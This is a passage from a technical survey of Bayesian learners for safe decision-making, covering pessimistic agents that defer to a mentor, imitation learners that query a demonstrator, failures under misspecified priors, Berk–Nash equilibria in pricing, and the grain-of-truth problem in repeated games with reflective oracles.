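3. Any plan that immediately causes E then has a worst-case value of 0. The agent picks a plan with a positive value if there is one, and otherwise lets the mentor act.

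The probability that the agent itself ever causes E for the first time is therefore at most (1 − β)/v. If the truth has a weight of 10⁻³ and the hell hypothesis a hundredth of that, then v is 10⁻⁵. Reducing this bound to 1% requires a β of 99.99999%.

The designers don't have to describe E to the agent, or even think of it. It is enough that a program with limited time and memory could recognize E and that the agent's list includes all hypotheses of that complexity. But designers who can't describe a danger can't work out v for it, so they can't tell whether their β is high enough. The theorem also applies to good events, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably not use a new cure unless the mentor had already used it. Once E has happened and rewards continue, the data refute the hell hypothesis and the protection ends.

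Respecting precedent is weaker than behaving like the mentor. Cohen and Hutter describe a mentor who chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails only ½. However pessimistic the agent is, it eventually chooses heads more than half the time. An observer would eventually be 99% sure that the choices don't come from a fair coin, which would rarely happen if the mentor made them all. So an event can become certain when the agent acts, even if it would be unlikely with the mentor acting alone.

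### An imitator that underestimates

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, address this with a learner that only tries to imitate a human demonstrator. It shortlists hypotheses about the demonstrator's policy by the same rule as Bengio and colleagues, with the same parameter α. The probability that it takes a given action is the lowest that any shortlisted hypothesis assigns to that action. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the learner queries the demonstrator, who then acts in its place.

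Suppose a doctor prescribes the new drug 70% of the time under one shortlisted hypothesis and 50% of the time under another, and otherwise prescribes the old one. The imitator then prescribes the new drug with probability 50% and the old one with probability 30%, and it queries the doctor with probability 20%. As long as the true hypothesis is on the shortlist, the imitator never chooses an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would, so it never takes an action that the demonstrator would never take.

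By the posterior floor, the truth stays on the shortlist forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. Cohen and colleagues also bound the queries. If |A| is the number of possible actions, then

the expected sum of (query probability)³ over all steps ≤ |A| · (24/w + 12) / α³.

A finite sum of cubes means the query probability goes to zero, but the number of queries may still be infinite. For example, if the query probability at step t were 1/√t, the sum of its cubes would be finite, but the imitator would query about 2,000 times in the first million steps and never stop.

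When the true model stays on the shortlist, nearly the same bound applies to the cube of the total gap between the imitator's action probabilities and the demonstrator's. If the environment also responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it, the KL divergence between the imitator's and demonstrator's distributions over the first t steps grows at most like t^(2/3), so the average per step goes to zero.

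The last theorem is about events that would be unlikely under the demonstrator. Write S for the right-hand side of the query bound and P for the event's probability over t steps if the demonstrator did everything. The probability that the event happens under the imitator while the truth is on the shortlist is then at most roughly

t² · S / (ln(t² · S / P))³.

This goes to zero as P does, and, unlike most guarantees for imitation, it doesn't require a limit on how bad the event can be.

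With w = 10⁻³, two actions and α = 10⁻⁵, which keeps the truth on the shortlist with 99% confidence, S is about 5 × 10¹⁹. At one step per second, the imitator could then query with 10% probability at every step for far longer than the age of the universe. Over 1,000 steps, the bound on unlikely events falls below 100% only if P is smaller than about 10 to the power of −158 million. The theorem therefore gives no useful bound for any realistic rare event, and only the property that impossible actions stay impossible is useful in practice.

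The imitator does much better in a toy example. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients, and each recommendation specifies four features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the agent says yes with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 531,441 hypotheses. A client leaves for good once the recommendations make some other set of preferences more than 100 times as likely as the client's own.

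Cohen and colleagues ran the imitator 20 times with α = 10⁻¹⁴, for 32,768 steps each time. It queried the travel agent about 487 times per run, or for about 4% of the expected 12,288 recommendations. No client left. With equal prior weights, the theorem's limit on the sum of cubes would be about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The example suggests that this limit is extremely loose for problems where each answer gives evidence about many hypotheses at once.

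The shortlist was still long after 1,000 steps. The leading hypothesis gave one possible recommendation a probability of 22%, but probabilities across the shortlist ranged from 11% to 44%, so the imitator used the lowest, 11%. Queries become rare if the shortlisted hypotheses come to agree, even if the shortlist doesn't shrink.

### The dependence on the prior weight

To keep the truth on the shortlist with confidence 1 − δ, the designers have to set α to about δ · w. The query bound is then about 24 · |A| / (δ³ · w⁴), so making the prior weight w ten times smaller makes the bound 10,000 times larger. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence on w⁴ a weakness and don't know whether a better proof could reduce it.

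In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano asked how the bound in the imitation result depends on the number of hypotheses. His hard case resembles the worst case of his active-learning problem, so with 1,000 hypotheses the imitator may need up to 999 queries. The theorem's bound grows roughly as the fourth power of the number of hypotheses, which leaves a wide gap between the unavoidable number of queries and the bound Cohen and colleagues can prove.

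One reply was the rule that counts only malicious hypotheses, which replaces 1/w with the ratio of their total prior weight to w. Another remedy, suggested in the published paper, is to let the demonstrator act for the first N steps and treat the resulting posterior as the new prior. If half of the weight is on hypotheses that make confident wrong predictions at each step, the truth's weight nearly doubles each time. Ten such steps can raise it from 10⁻³ to about a half, which reduces S from about 5 × 10¹⁹ to about 10⁹ with two actions and δ = 0.01.

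Cohen and colleagues concede that this fails when the wrong hypotheses err one at a time, which is Christiano's hard case, because the truth's weight then rises only slightly with each step. Even the favourable case doesn't help if w is as small as 2^(−10¹⁴), the guess made in the same thread. If the weight doubled once per second, it would take about three million years to approach 1.

### Querying when the expected loss is high

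A learner that considers every hypothesis above a cutoff ignores the differences in their weights. Doshi-Velez, Pineau and Roy (2012), in *Reinforcement learning with limited reinforcement*, use the weights to decide when to query. For each action, their learner calculates the loss under each hypothesis, relative to the best action under that hypothesis, and averages these losses by posterior weight to get an expected loss. If the smallest expected loss exceeds the loss assigned to a query, the learner asks an expert for the right action.

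They tested the rule on six standard planning problems in which the learner can't see the full state of the world. In one of them, a tiger hides behind one of two doors, and the learner can listen before it opens one. The learner kept 50 sampled hypotheses and had 5,000 interactions with each problem, and they repeated every test ten times. Compared with a learner that never asked, its final reward was 60 higher in the tiger problem and 125 higher in a grid-world navigation problem. It performed fairly steadily from the start and generally asked less often over time. In a problem about a space shuttle, the learner that never asked had nearly caught up by the end.

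These gains show the value of having an expert more than the value of the rule for when to ask. Neither learner saw its rewards, and only the one that asked the expert could infer them from the answers. A comparison with a learner that asked equally often, but at random, would have isolated the effect of the rule.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues also prove that the learner makes only finitely many queries. The learner asks only when its hypotheses disagree, so each answer rules out at least one of them, or a small region of them if they form a continuum. The proof doesn't give a number for how many queries that takes. It also requires answers to rule hypotheses out, whereas in the tests a conflicting answer only reduced a hypothesis's weight, because the expert might be wrong.

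Averaging over hypotheses prevents many false alarms, but a true hypothesis can have too little influence if the data have made it look improbable. A hypothesis with a posterior weight of 10⁻⁵ can trigger a query by itself only if its predicted loss is more than 100,000 times the reward lost by asking. Suppose a query reduces reward by one unit and the risk tolerance is one in a million, so a catastrophe counts as a loss of a million units. If an action is certain to cause a catastrophe under the hypothesis, the expected loss is 10 units and the learner asks. If the risk under the hypothesis is 5%, the expected loss is half a unit and the learner goes ahead. A guardrail with the same hypothesis on its shortlist and a limit of 1% would block the action in that case.

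## What goes wrong when no hypothesis in the prior is true?

When no hypothesis in the prior is true, a learner can become almost certain of something false, and more data can make it more certain. The problem is worse if the learner's beliefs also determine which data it sees, because it may then settle on a bad choice forever or never stop switching between choices.

### A rate that is not on the list

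Suppose a learner thinks an arm causes a catastrophe either never or once in 10 pulls, and gives each hypothesis a probability of one half. The true rate is one in 1,000, so the first 100 pulls have a 90% chance of all being safe. After such a run, the learner gives "one in 10" a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁵, because 100 safe pulls would be very unlikely at that rate. It puts the risk of the next pull at about 3 in a million, which is nearly 400 times too low, and treats the arm as safe. During the run, its estimate falls from 5% to almost zero and passes the true value only once, after about 44 safe pulls.

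If an arm causes a catastrophe once in 1,000 pulls on average, a prior with only two hypotheses, "never" and "once in 10 pulls on average", contains no true hypothesis. The first catastrophe rules out "never", so the learner becomes certain of the other rate, which is 100 times too high. No later observation can correct this error, because every other hypothesis has zero probability.

A guardrail that uses the highest risk on its shortlist doesn't help here, because the true hypothesis was never on the shortlist. With α = 0.001, "one in 10" drops off after 66 safe pulls, and the guardrail then estimates the risk as exactly zero.

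### Where beliefs settle

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed without assuming that the truth is among the hypotheses that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on a set he called the asymptotic carrier. For independent observations, this set consists of the hypotheses closest to the truth in relative entropy. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a similar result for very large sets of hypotheses and gave conditions that determine how fast the posterior concentrates.

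The reason is the same as for a learner with a true hypothesis. Each observation shifts the log odds in favour of one hypothesis over another, on average by

(relative entropy of the second from the truth) − (relative entropy of the first from the truth).

The closest hypothesis therefore wins in the long run, however far from the truth it is.

In the example, "never" gives a catastrophe zero probability, so its relative entropy from the truth is infinite. "One in 10" is therefore the closest hypothesis by this measure, although zero is numerically much closer to the true rate of one in 1,000.

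The outcome reverses if the learner replaces "never" with "one in a million". The relative entropy from the truth is 0.006 nats per pull for "one in a million" and 0.1 for "one in 10". A catastrophe is strong evidence for the higher rate, but about 110 safe pulls cancel it, and catastrophes occur only about once in 1,000 pulls. The learner therefore becomes certain of "one in a million", which is 1,000 times too low. It would reach the same conclusion for any true rate between one in a million and about one in 110.

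The hypothesis that predicts best can still lead to poor decisions. Suppose the risky arm earns 1 per pull, a riskless arm earns 0.5, and the risk tolerance τ is one in 10,000, so a catastrophe loses 10,000 units.

| Hypothesis | Relative entropy from the truth (nats per pull) | Expected penalty per pull | Recommended arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.006 | 0.01 | Risky |
| One in 10 | 0.1 | 1,000 | Riskless |
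| One in 1,000 (the truth) | 0 | 10 | Riskless |

The learner settles on "one in a million", keeps pulling the risky arm and loses 9.5 units per pull. "One in 10" would have led to the right choice, even though it is about 17 times farther from the truth in relative entropy. This is possible because relative entropy measures how well a hypothesis predicts the data and doesn't depend on how large the loss from a catastrophe is.

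### When beliefs never settle

When several hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the posterior may never converge, as an example from Berk shows. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, consider a learner whose only hypotheses are that a coin lands heads 20% or 80% of the time. If the coin is fair, both are equally wrong. Each head multiplies the odds for "80%" by four and each tail divides them by four, so the log odds follow a random walk and the posterior never converges.

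The learner is nevertheless very confident most of the time. After 10,000 tosses, it has a 93% chance of favouring one of the two hypotheses by at least a million to one. The favoured hypothesis keeps changing as the tosses continue.

A unique closest hypothesis removes this problem, but the learner may need more data to find it than if that hypothesis were true. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, "80%" is the closer hypothesis, but after 50 tosses there is still about a 10% chance that the evidence doesn't favour it. That chance would be about two in a million if the coin landed heads 80% of the time.

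Demski and Garrabrant's list of what can go wrong without realizability includes endless oscillation, miscalibrated probabilities, and arbitrarily bad estimates of averages. The learner that is certain of "one in 10" has the last two faults, since it forever forecasts a 10% risk for something that happens 0.1% of the time.

### A regression with too many easy points

Misspecification can also cause problems when the list contains a good enough hypothesis. Grünwald and van Ommen tested this with linear regression, in which a learner models a number as a weighted sum of input variables plus random noise. One experiment had 50 candidate variables and another had 100, but only four mattered. The learner wasn't told how many mattered and averaged over models with different numbers of variables.

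In all of the learner's hypotheses, the noise had the same variance everywhere. In the data, about half the points had no noise, because every variable and the outcome were exactly zero. The other half had noise with a variance of 1/20. The noiseless points lie exactly on the line that the learner should find. One of the hypotheses had the correct weights for the four variables and the correct average variance of 1/40.

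Even so, the learner gave most of its posterior weight to models with far too many variables. After 100 data points, with 50 candidates, its squared prediction error, averaged over time and over 30 runs, was still about three times that of the best hypothesis. It was also overconfident, predicting smaller errors than it made. It eventually recovered, but needed much more data with 100 candidates. In a control experiment with the same noise level at every point, the learner did very well, and doubling the number of candidates hardly affected its performance.

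This is consistent with the bound on log loss relative to any hypothesis, which holds even when all the hypotheses are false. The learner's log loss was excellent because its mixture averaged over many complicated models that agreed at zero and disagreed elsewhere. The average could therefore imitate noise that varied from point to point, which no single hypothesis could do. A low log loss implies a low squared error for any one of these hypotheses, but not for a mixture of them, so the learner could predict well by log loss and badly by squared error.

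### A lower learning rate

As a remedy, Grünwald and van Ommen propose making the learner update more slowly. The learner takes the probability that each hypothesis gave the data, raises it to a power η, called the learning rate, and multiplies the result by the hypothesis's prior weight. A rate of 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating, and at a rate of 0 the learner never changes its beliefs.

Their method, SafeBayes, chooses the rate from the data. For each rate in a range from 1 down to 1/256, it goes through the observations in order. Before each observation, it computes the posterior under that rate, then records the hypotheses' log losses on the observation, averaged by posterior weight. It picks the rate with the lowest total. Ordinary log loss is computed on the averaged forecast, so a mixture can score better than every hypothesis in it, whereas averaging the individual losses gives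 no credit for this.

In a simpler version of the experiment with 100 data points, SafeBayes chose a rate of about 0.4 and predicted well. In the main experiments, it needed about twice as many points to reach a given error as it did with correctly specified data. This is about the best one could hope for, since half the points carried almost no information. Choosing the rate that made the data most probable, which is the usual Bayesian criterion, failed badly.

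The experiments show that the failure can occur with ordinary models and priors. However, Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose the data to cause trouble, and they leave open whether real data often behave this way. The problems persisted on a smaller scale when the easy points also had a little noise.

A lower learning rate also does little for the learner whose prior omits the true catastrophe rate. With η = 0.1, the learner still gives "one in 10" a probability of 26% after 100 safe pulls, instead of 3 × 10⁻⁵, so it stays cautious for longer. But after 1,000 safe pulls it is as confident as an ordinary learner is after 100. The first catastrophe still rules out "never", because a catastrophe has zero likelihood under that hypothesis, and zero raised to any positive power is zero. A fixed learning rate changes how fast the log odds grow but not their direction, so the learner still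 becomes certain of the same wrong rate.

The convergence theorem behind SafeBayes does not apply when a hypothesis gives a catastrophe zero probability. The theorem requires a fixed limit on the ratio between the probabilities that any two hypotheses give to the same outcome, and a zero probability breaks any such limit.

### When the learner chooses its data

In the regression experiments, the learner's beliefs did not affect the data it received. A seller sees demand only at the prices it charges, so its beliefs affect its data through the prices it chooses. The hypothesis closest to the true demand can then differ from one price to the next.

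Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define a resting point for such a learner. Two conditions must hold:

1. The learner's strategy is optimal given its beliefs.
2. Its beliefs give weight only to the hypotheses that are closest in relative entropy to the data which that strategy produces.

Familiar ideas such as Nash equilibrium are special cases of Berk–Nash equilibrium in which the learner's hypotheses include the truth. The survey *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) reports that the stable outcomes of many misspecified learning processes are Berk–Nash equilibria, but a learner might not reach a stable outcome.

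Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, show this with a seller who is wrong about how strongly customers respond to price. The seller has two hypotheses, that demand is generally high or generally low, and both contain this error. The table uses their model with invented numbers. In each case the best price is 6 under the high-demand hypothesis and 4 under the low-demand hypothesis, and daily sales vary around the true average with a standard deviation of 1.

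| Seller's error | Price | Sales if demand is high | Sales if demand is low | True average sales | Hypothesis favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underestimates the response to price | 6 | 6 | 2 | 3 | Low demand |
| Underestimates the response to price | 4 | 8 | 4 | 7 | High demand |
| Overestimates the response to price | 6 | 12 | 4 | 9 | High demand |
| Overestimates the response to price | 4 | 16 | 8 | 11 | Low demand |

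A seller that underestimates how strongly demand responds to price can never settle on a price. When it believes that demand is high, it charges 6, sells only 3 units and starts to believe that demand is low. It then lowers the price to 4, sells 7 units and goes back to believing that demand is high. A typical day of sales shifts the odds by a factor of about 55 against the hypothesis on which the seller based the price.

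With Thompson sampling, this seller charges each price half the time in the long run. A price of 4 brings in 28 a day and a price of 6 only 18, so the seller earns on average 5 a day less than it would by always charging 4, however much data it collects. If these are the only two prices, the only Berk–Nash equilibrium is to charge each half the time while thinking both hypotheses equally likely. The Thompson sampler matches those frequencies, but its beliefs keep swinging between the two hypotheses. Dai and colleagues prove that only the probability distribution of its beliefs converges.

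*Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles* (Nyarko, 1991) is credited with discovering that a monopolist with a wrong model of demand can cycle between prices forever. This doesn't require random exploration, since a seller who always charges the price with the highest expected revenue would also go back and forth in the example.

A seller who overestimates the response to price has the opposite problem. Each price produces evidence for the hypothesis under which that price is best, so the seller soon settles on one price. If it starts with equal beliefs, it has a 50% chance of charging 4 forever, which brings in 44 a day instead of 54. Both outcomes are Berk–Nash equilibria, and which one the seller reaches depends on luck in the first few days.

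Sometimes one hypothesis fits better whichever arm the learner pulls. The posterior then converges to that hypothesis, but the learner settles on the better arm only if the hypothesis ranks it first. Suppose two arms earn 1.0 and 0.9 on average. One hypothesis predicts 0.8 and 0.9, which favors the worse arm, and the other predicts 2 and 0, which favors the better arm. The first fits better on both arms, so the learner becomes certain of it, picks the worse arm and loses an average of 0.1 per step forever.

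Patience can make matters worse. In 2017, Drew Fudenberg, Gleb Romanyuk and Philipp Strack analysed misspecified learners who choose their own data. According to Dai and colleagues, they showed that a patient learner's beliefs may fail to converge even though a short-sighted learner's beliefs do. A patient learner is willing to give up immediate reward for information, but when every hypothesis is false, more information doesn't necessarily bring it closer to a good decision.

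Endless cycling may be fairly unusual, though. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021) prove that beliefs and actions converge in a class of problems with continuous states and actions, where a single number summarizes the learner's beliefs. Dai and colleagues find that permanent fluctuation among all the hypotheses requires stricter conditions as the list gets longer, so they expect learners with long lists to settle on one hypothesis or fluctuate among a few. A lasting wrong choice is therefore the more likely failure for such learners.

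### Reward lost to a wrong prior

A prior can also be wrong in a milder sense, by giving the right hypotheses the wrong weights. Suppose nature draws the environment from one prior and the learner uses another. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, bound how much reward a Thompson sampler loses as a result. Let ε be the total variation distance between the two priors, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Let H be the number of steps and B the largest possible gap between the average rewards of two arms. The expected loss is then at most

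2 · H² · ε · B.

The proof compares the learner with one that uses the right prior:

1. After any number of steps, the posteriors of the two learners differ by at most 2ε on average.
2. A Thompson sampler acts on a single draw from its posterior, so the two learners can choose differently at a given step with a probability of at most 2ε.
3. Over H steps, the probability that they ever choose differently is at most 2Hε.
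4. If they do, the difference in reward is at most HB.

With ε = 1%, B = 1 and 10 steps, the loss is at most 2 units out of a possible 10. With 50 steps, the bound reaches 50 units, the most the learner could lose. Simchowitz and colleagues construct priors for which the loss is about a quarter of the bound, in problems with many more arms than steps, so the growth with H² is not just a weakness of the proof.

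This bound contrasts with the grain-of-truth condition. Given a very long time, a learner can correct its beliefs even if its prior puts only a tiny weight on the true environment. A news site that can suggest only a few articles before a reader leaves doesn't have that time, so positive weight alone guarantees little.

The bound is also of little use for catastrophes, because the loss it allows scales with B. If a catastrophe causes a loss of a million units, the bound guarantees a loss below one unit over 10 steps only when the two priors differ by less than 5 in a billion.

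*Generator-Mediated Bandits* (2025) gives a comparable bound for a learner with an inaccurate model of how its choices turn into treatments. Here ε measures the error of that model, and the bound for linear rewards includes a term of order T√(εT) after T steps. This term grows faster than T, so the longer the learner plans to use the model, the more accurate the model has to be.

### Regret that grows with time

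Regret grows linearly when the learner keeps losing a fixed amount per step. A linear bandit learner, which assumes that reward is a weighted sum of an arm's known features, can fail this way after very little data.

Suppose a doctor can prescribe 1, 2 or 3 units of a drug, with true benefits of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2, but assumes that the benefit is proportional to the dose. If the drug helps at all, this assumption implies that the largest dose is best, so the doctor prescribes 3 units and sees a benefit of about 0.2. The doctor infers a benefit of about 0.07 per unit, or 0.13 for 2 units. The doctor therefore keeps prescribing 3 units, and each patient gets 0.7 less benefit than 2 units would give.

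Ordinary exploration methods don't solve this problem. They try an arm when the learner is unsure of its reward, but this doctor thinks that every patient on 3 units also reveals the effect of the other doses. After 1,000 patients, the doctor is confident about the effect of 2 units without having prescribed that dose to anyone.

The loss is smaller if the learner has a model that is nearly right for every arm. Suppose its predictions are never off by more than ε. Then

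true reward of the best arm ≤ its predicted reward + ε ≤ predicted reward of the chosen arm + ε ≤ true reward of the chosen arm + 2ε.

The learner loses at most 2ε per step, or 2εT over T steps. This total grows linearly in T, but slowly if ε is small. The doctor does worse because the data from a single dose lead to a model accurate only for that dose.

Simulations in an earlier version of Dai and colleagues' paper, also called *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2025), show the same pattern for Thompson sampling. Over 50 runs with a misspecified model, average regret stayed roughly constant instead of shrinking. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) likewise has a bound in which the penalty per step for an imperfect model doesn't vanish with time. It cites a result by Cai and colleagues that such a penalty depends on the square root of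 the model's excess log loss, and that this dependence is unavoidable in general. At that rate, cutting the penalty to a tenth requires cutting the excess log loss to a hundredth.

Other simulations look more encouraging. *Thompson Sampling Algorithm for Stochastic Games* (2026) tested four families of differently shaped priors, and regret grew more slowly than time with all of them. This is good evidence that the exact shape of a prior often matters little. It is much weaker evidence about a learner whose hypotheses all share the same false assumption, as the doctor's do.

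### Queries when every hypothesis makes mistakes

Misspecification also makes queries less informative. An agnostic learner tries only to find a hypothesis that is nearly as good as the best one, without assuming that any hypothesis is always right.

Suppose two hypotheses, A and B, each give a yes-or-no prediction of whether a patient will react badly to a drug. They agree on 89% of patients and disagree on the other 11%. Where they disagree, A is right 54.5% of the time and B 45.5%. If both are always right when they agree, A is wrong for about 5% of all patients and B for about 6%.

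The learner can save queries by asking only about patients on whom the two hypotheses disagree, since only those patients provide any evidence about which hypothesis is better. But each answer favors the better hypothesis only slightly more often than the worse one, so the learner needs about 325 answers to identify the better one with 95% confidence. If one of the two were always right, a single answer would be enough. Choosing the questions more cleverly can't reduce the number needed.

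In general, let L be the error rate of the best hypothesis and ε the difference in error rates that the learner wants to detect. Two hypotheses can differ by ε while disagreeing about roughly a fraction 2L of the inputs. The bias of the coin is then about ε/(4L), and the number of tosses needed to detect a bias grows with one over its square. The learner therefore needs a number of queries proportional to at least

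L² / ε².

When L is 5%, a learner needs about 28,000 queries to detect a difference of 0.1 percentage points and about 27 billion to detect a difference of one in a million. The same L²/ε² scaling explains the L · T term in the query bound of Beygelzimer and colleagues. After T examples, a learner can typically tell error rates apart to within about √(L/T), and substituting this for ε turns L²/ε² into L · T.

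A learner that wrongly assumes realizability will ask far too few questions. If it discards a hypothesis after one wrong answer, its first query about a disputed patient eliminates either A or B, with a 45.5% chance of eliminating A, the better one. Only one hypothesis then remains, so there are no more disagreements to resolve and the learner never asks again.

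## Can learners satisfy the assumption about one another?

Learners can satisfy the assumption about one another, but the known solutions either restrict them to a narrow set of strategies or give them all the same reflective oracle, an idealised device that no computer can fully implement. The problem is hard because each learner's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the others, so its hypotheses must include strategies that the others adopt because of their own hypotheses. Game theorists took up the problem because Kalai and Lehrer had shown that much would follow from solving it.

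### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can raise its expected payoff by changing only its own strategy. In an ε-equilibrium, a player can gain at most ε by doing so. Kalai and Lehrer consider players who repeat the same game forever. Each player knows its own payoffs, sees everyone's past moves and gives later payoffs less weight. It plays a strategy that is optimal given its beliefs about the others' strategies.

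Suppose that every player's beliefs contain a grain of truth about the strategies actually in use, or at least satisfy absolute continuity. Then, for any ε above zero, there is with probability one a time after which play always resembles that of some ε-equilibrium, in the sense that the probabilities of all future events differ by less than ε. In outline, the argument has four steps:

1. A player's own strategy and its beliefs about the others together give a forecast of the whole game. Because of the grain of truth, this forecast merges with the true probabilities.
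2. The player's strategy is optimal under its forecast, so once the forecast is accurate, the player earns about what it expects.
3. The player may still be wrong about how the others would respond to moves it never makes. Now imagine changing the others' strategies only at those points, so that they would respond as the player expects. Everyone sees all the moves, so the others can tell who deviated.
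4. The changed strategies produce the same play as before, and no player can gain much by deviating from them. They therefore form an ε-equilibrium.

Step 3 is why the theorem establishes only that play resembles an equilibrium. The players' real strategies may not form one, because a player may avoid a profitable move out of a mistaken fear of the response. *Limits to Rational Learning* (Levy, 2015) stresses that play may also resemble different equilibria at different times.

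Kalai and Lehrer left open whether play must come to resemble an exact equilibrium. Levy constructs a six-player game in which it never does, although all the beliefs contain a grain of truth. From time to time, two of the players make a joint move that leaves the other four to choose between left and right. On the nth such occasion, the four players' beliefs about one of the first two are off by δₙ³, which leads each of the four to play left with probability ½ + δₙ. If δₙ shrinks like 1/√n, the errors in belief have a finite sum, so the beliefs can still contain a grain of truth. But the evidence that the four are not playing an exact equilibrium grows with the sum of δₙ², which is infinite. An observer of the whole infinite game could therefore distinguish it with certainty from the play of any exact equilibrium.

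This objection is limited. Levy points out that the payoffs in the example are highly unusual, and he leaves open whether the same thing can happen in typical games or two-player games. Kalai and Lehrer had also proved that play approaches exact equilibria if one looks only a fixed number of rounds ahead.

### A set that contains its own best responses

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose every day whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 4 and its partner 0. Each day's payoff counts 90% as much as the previous day's. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) considers strategies that cooperate until a set day or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever. The set day can be any day or never.

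If Ann is sure that Bob will defect from day 10, her best response is to defect from day 9. If Bob is sure that Ann will defect from day 9, his best response is to defect from day 8, so Ann's belief is false. Two players who are each certain of the other's strategy can both be right only if both defect from the first day or both plan never to defect first.

The problem disappears if each player gives positive weight to every strategy on the list. Once anyone has defected, every listed opponent defects forever, so the player should do the same. The player only has to choose when to defect first, and every possible choice is a strategy on the list. Each player's best response therefore has positive weight in the other's beliefs, whatever the exact weights are. By Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, the two players end up near an equilibrium, and here they either cooperate forever or defect forever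 from some day on.

But the assumption fails if the list also includes tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Suppose Ann assigns a probability of nearly 80% to Bob defecting from day 2 onward, nearly 20% to tit for tat, and tiny probabilities to everything else. Her best response is to cooperate on day 1 and defect on day 2. If Bob cooperates on day 2, he is probably playing tit for tat, and she should go back to cooperating. This plan has an expected total payoff of about 15.3, compared with 14.9 for the best strategy on the list. Her plan isn't on the list, because the original strategies never return to cooperation after defecting and tit for tat never defects first. Bob's beliefs therefore assign zero probability to Ann's strategy.

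Leike and colleagues consider this typical because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environment it is learning about, and two players can't each be more powerful than the other.

### The impossibility results

In matching pennies, each of two players shows heads or tails. The matcher earns 1 if the coins match, and otherwise the mismatcher earns 1. Suppose that both play optimally given beliefs that contain a grain of truth, that each round counts 90% as much as the one before, and that neither player ever randomises. These assumptions contradict one another:

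1. Each player's forecasts merge with the truth. Since nobody randomises, each becomes nearly certain of the other's next move.
2. A player who is nearly certain of the next move can earn almost 1 in that round. After that it can expect at least ½ per round by responding to whichever move it thinks more likely. Its expected average payoff is therefore at least about 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.
3. Merging also makes the players' expected payoffs accurate, so both must really average about 0.55 or more. But their payoffs in each round add up to exactly 1.

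Both players' priors can therefore contain a grain of truth in this game only if at least one player randomises. But a Bayesian player never has to randomise, because there is always an optimal strategy that is deterministic.

John Nachbar proved a general theorem about this conflict in 1997. It concerns two-player repeated games and the set of strategies that each player considers possible. In outline, he showed that for many games three conditions cannot all hold:

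- The players learn to predict the course of play whenever both use strategies from these sets.
- The sets are rich and symmetric, so that if one player's set contains a strategy, the other's contains equally simple variants of it.
- Each player's set contains a strategy that is optimal given that player's beliefs.

Matching pennies shows why. Suppose the matcher's optimal strategy never randomises and belongs to the set. A rich set for the mismatcher then contains a strategy that predicts the matcher's next move and plays the opposite, so the matcher loses every round. But by the first condition, the matcher would learn to predict this opponent, and an optimal strategy would then start to win. The theorem does not apply to the list of strategies for the prisoner's dilemma because that list is far from rich, as the trouble with tit for tat shows.

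Dean Foster and Peyton Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, prove that in some very simple games of incomplete information, players almost never learn to predict their opponents even approximately, and almost never come close to a Nash equilibrium. The result doesn't depend on a rich set of strategies, but it requires players to be uncertain about each other's payoffs. Suppose each player's payoffs in matching pennies differ slightly from 1 and 0 by private amounts drawn once from a continuous range. The probability that two moves are exactly equally good is then zero, so an optimal player has no reason to randomise, and the contradiction returns.

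The continuous range is essential here. Levy restates a theorem of Kalai and Lehrer for games in which each player's payoffs come from a discrete list, with probabilities that everyone knows. If the players start from an equilibrium of such a game, they eventually play almost as if they knew one another's payoffs. The true payoffs can have positive prior weight when they come from a discrete list, but not when they come from a continuous range.

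### Reflective oracles

The matching-pennies argument doesn't rule out players who randomise when two moves are equally good. Leike and colleagues use this exception in their work with reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Does program T, given input x, output 1 with probability greater than p?" The programs may toss coins and call the oracle, so some questions are indirectly about the oracle's own answers.

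This can lead to a paradox. Suppose a program queries whether it will output 1 with probability above ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Either definite answer would be wrong.

The oracle's rules avoid this problem by allowing some random answers. The oracle must answer yes if the true probability is above p and no if it is below p, but it may answer at random if the two are equal. In the example, the oracle answers yes half the time, so the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly ½, which is the case where a random answer is allowed. If the program asked about a threshold of 0.3 instead, the oracle would have to answer yes 70% of the time. Some programs never finish, and the oracle assigns their missing probabilities consistently.

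Now take all the programs that may call the oracle and treat each one as a possible environment. Leike and colleagues show that this class contains the learners as well:

1. The learner's mixture is a weighted average of all the programs. A program with access to the oracle can compute it, so the mixture belongs to the class too.
2. The oracle also lets a program calculate how much each action is worth in any environment of the class, to any desired precision.
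3. Precision alone isn't enough to choose an action, because no finite calculation can confirm that two values are exactly equal. The learner therefore constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability (value of A − value of B + 1)/2 and asks the oracle whether this exceeds ½. If A is worth 0.7 and B is worth 0.6, the probability is 0.55 and the oracle must answer yes. If they are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, and either choice is optimal.
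4. An optimal strategy is therefore itself a program in the class. So is a computable game that contains other learners of the same kind, and it has a positive weight in every learner's prior.

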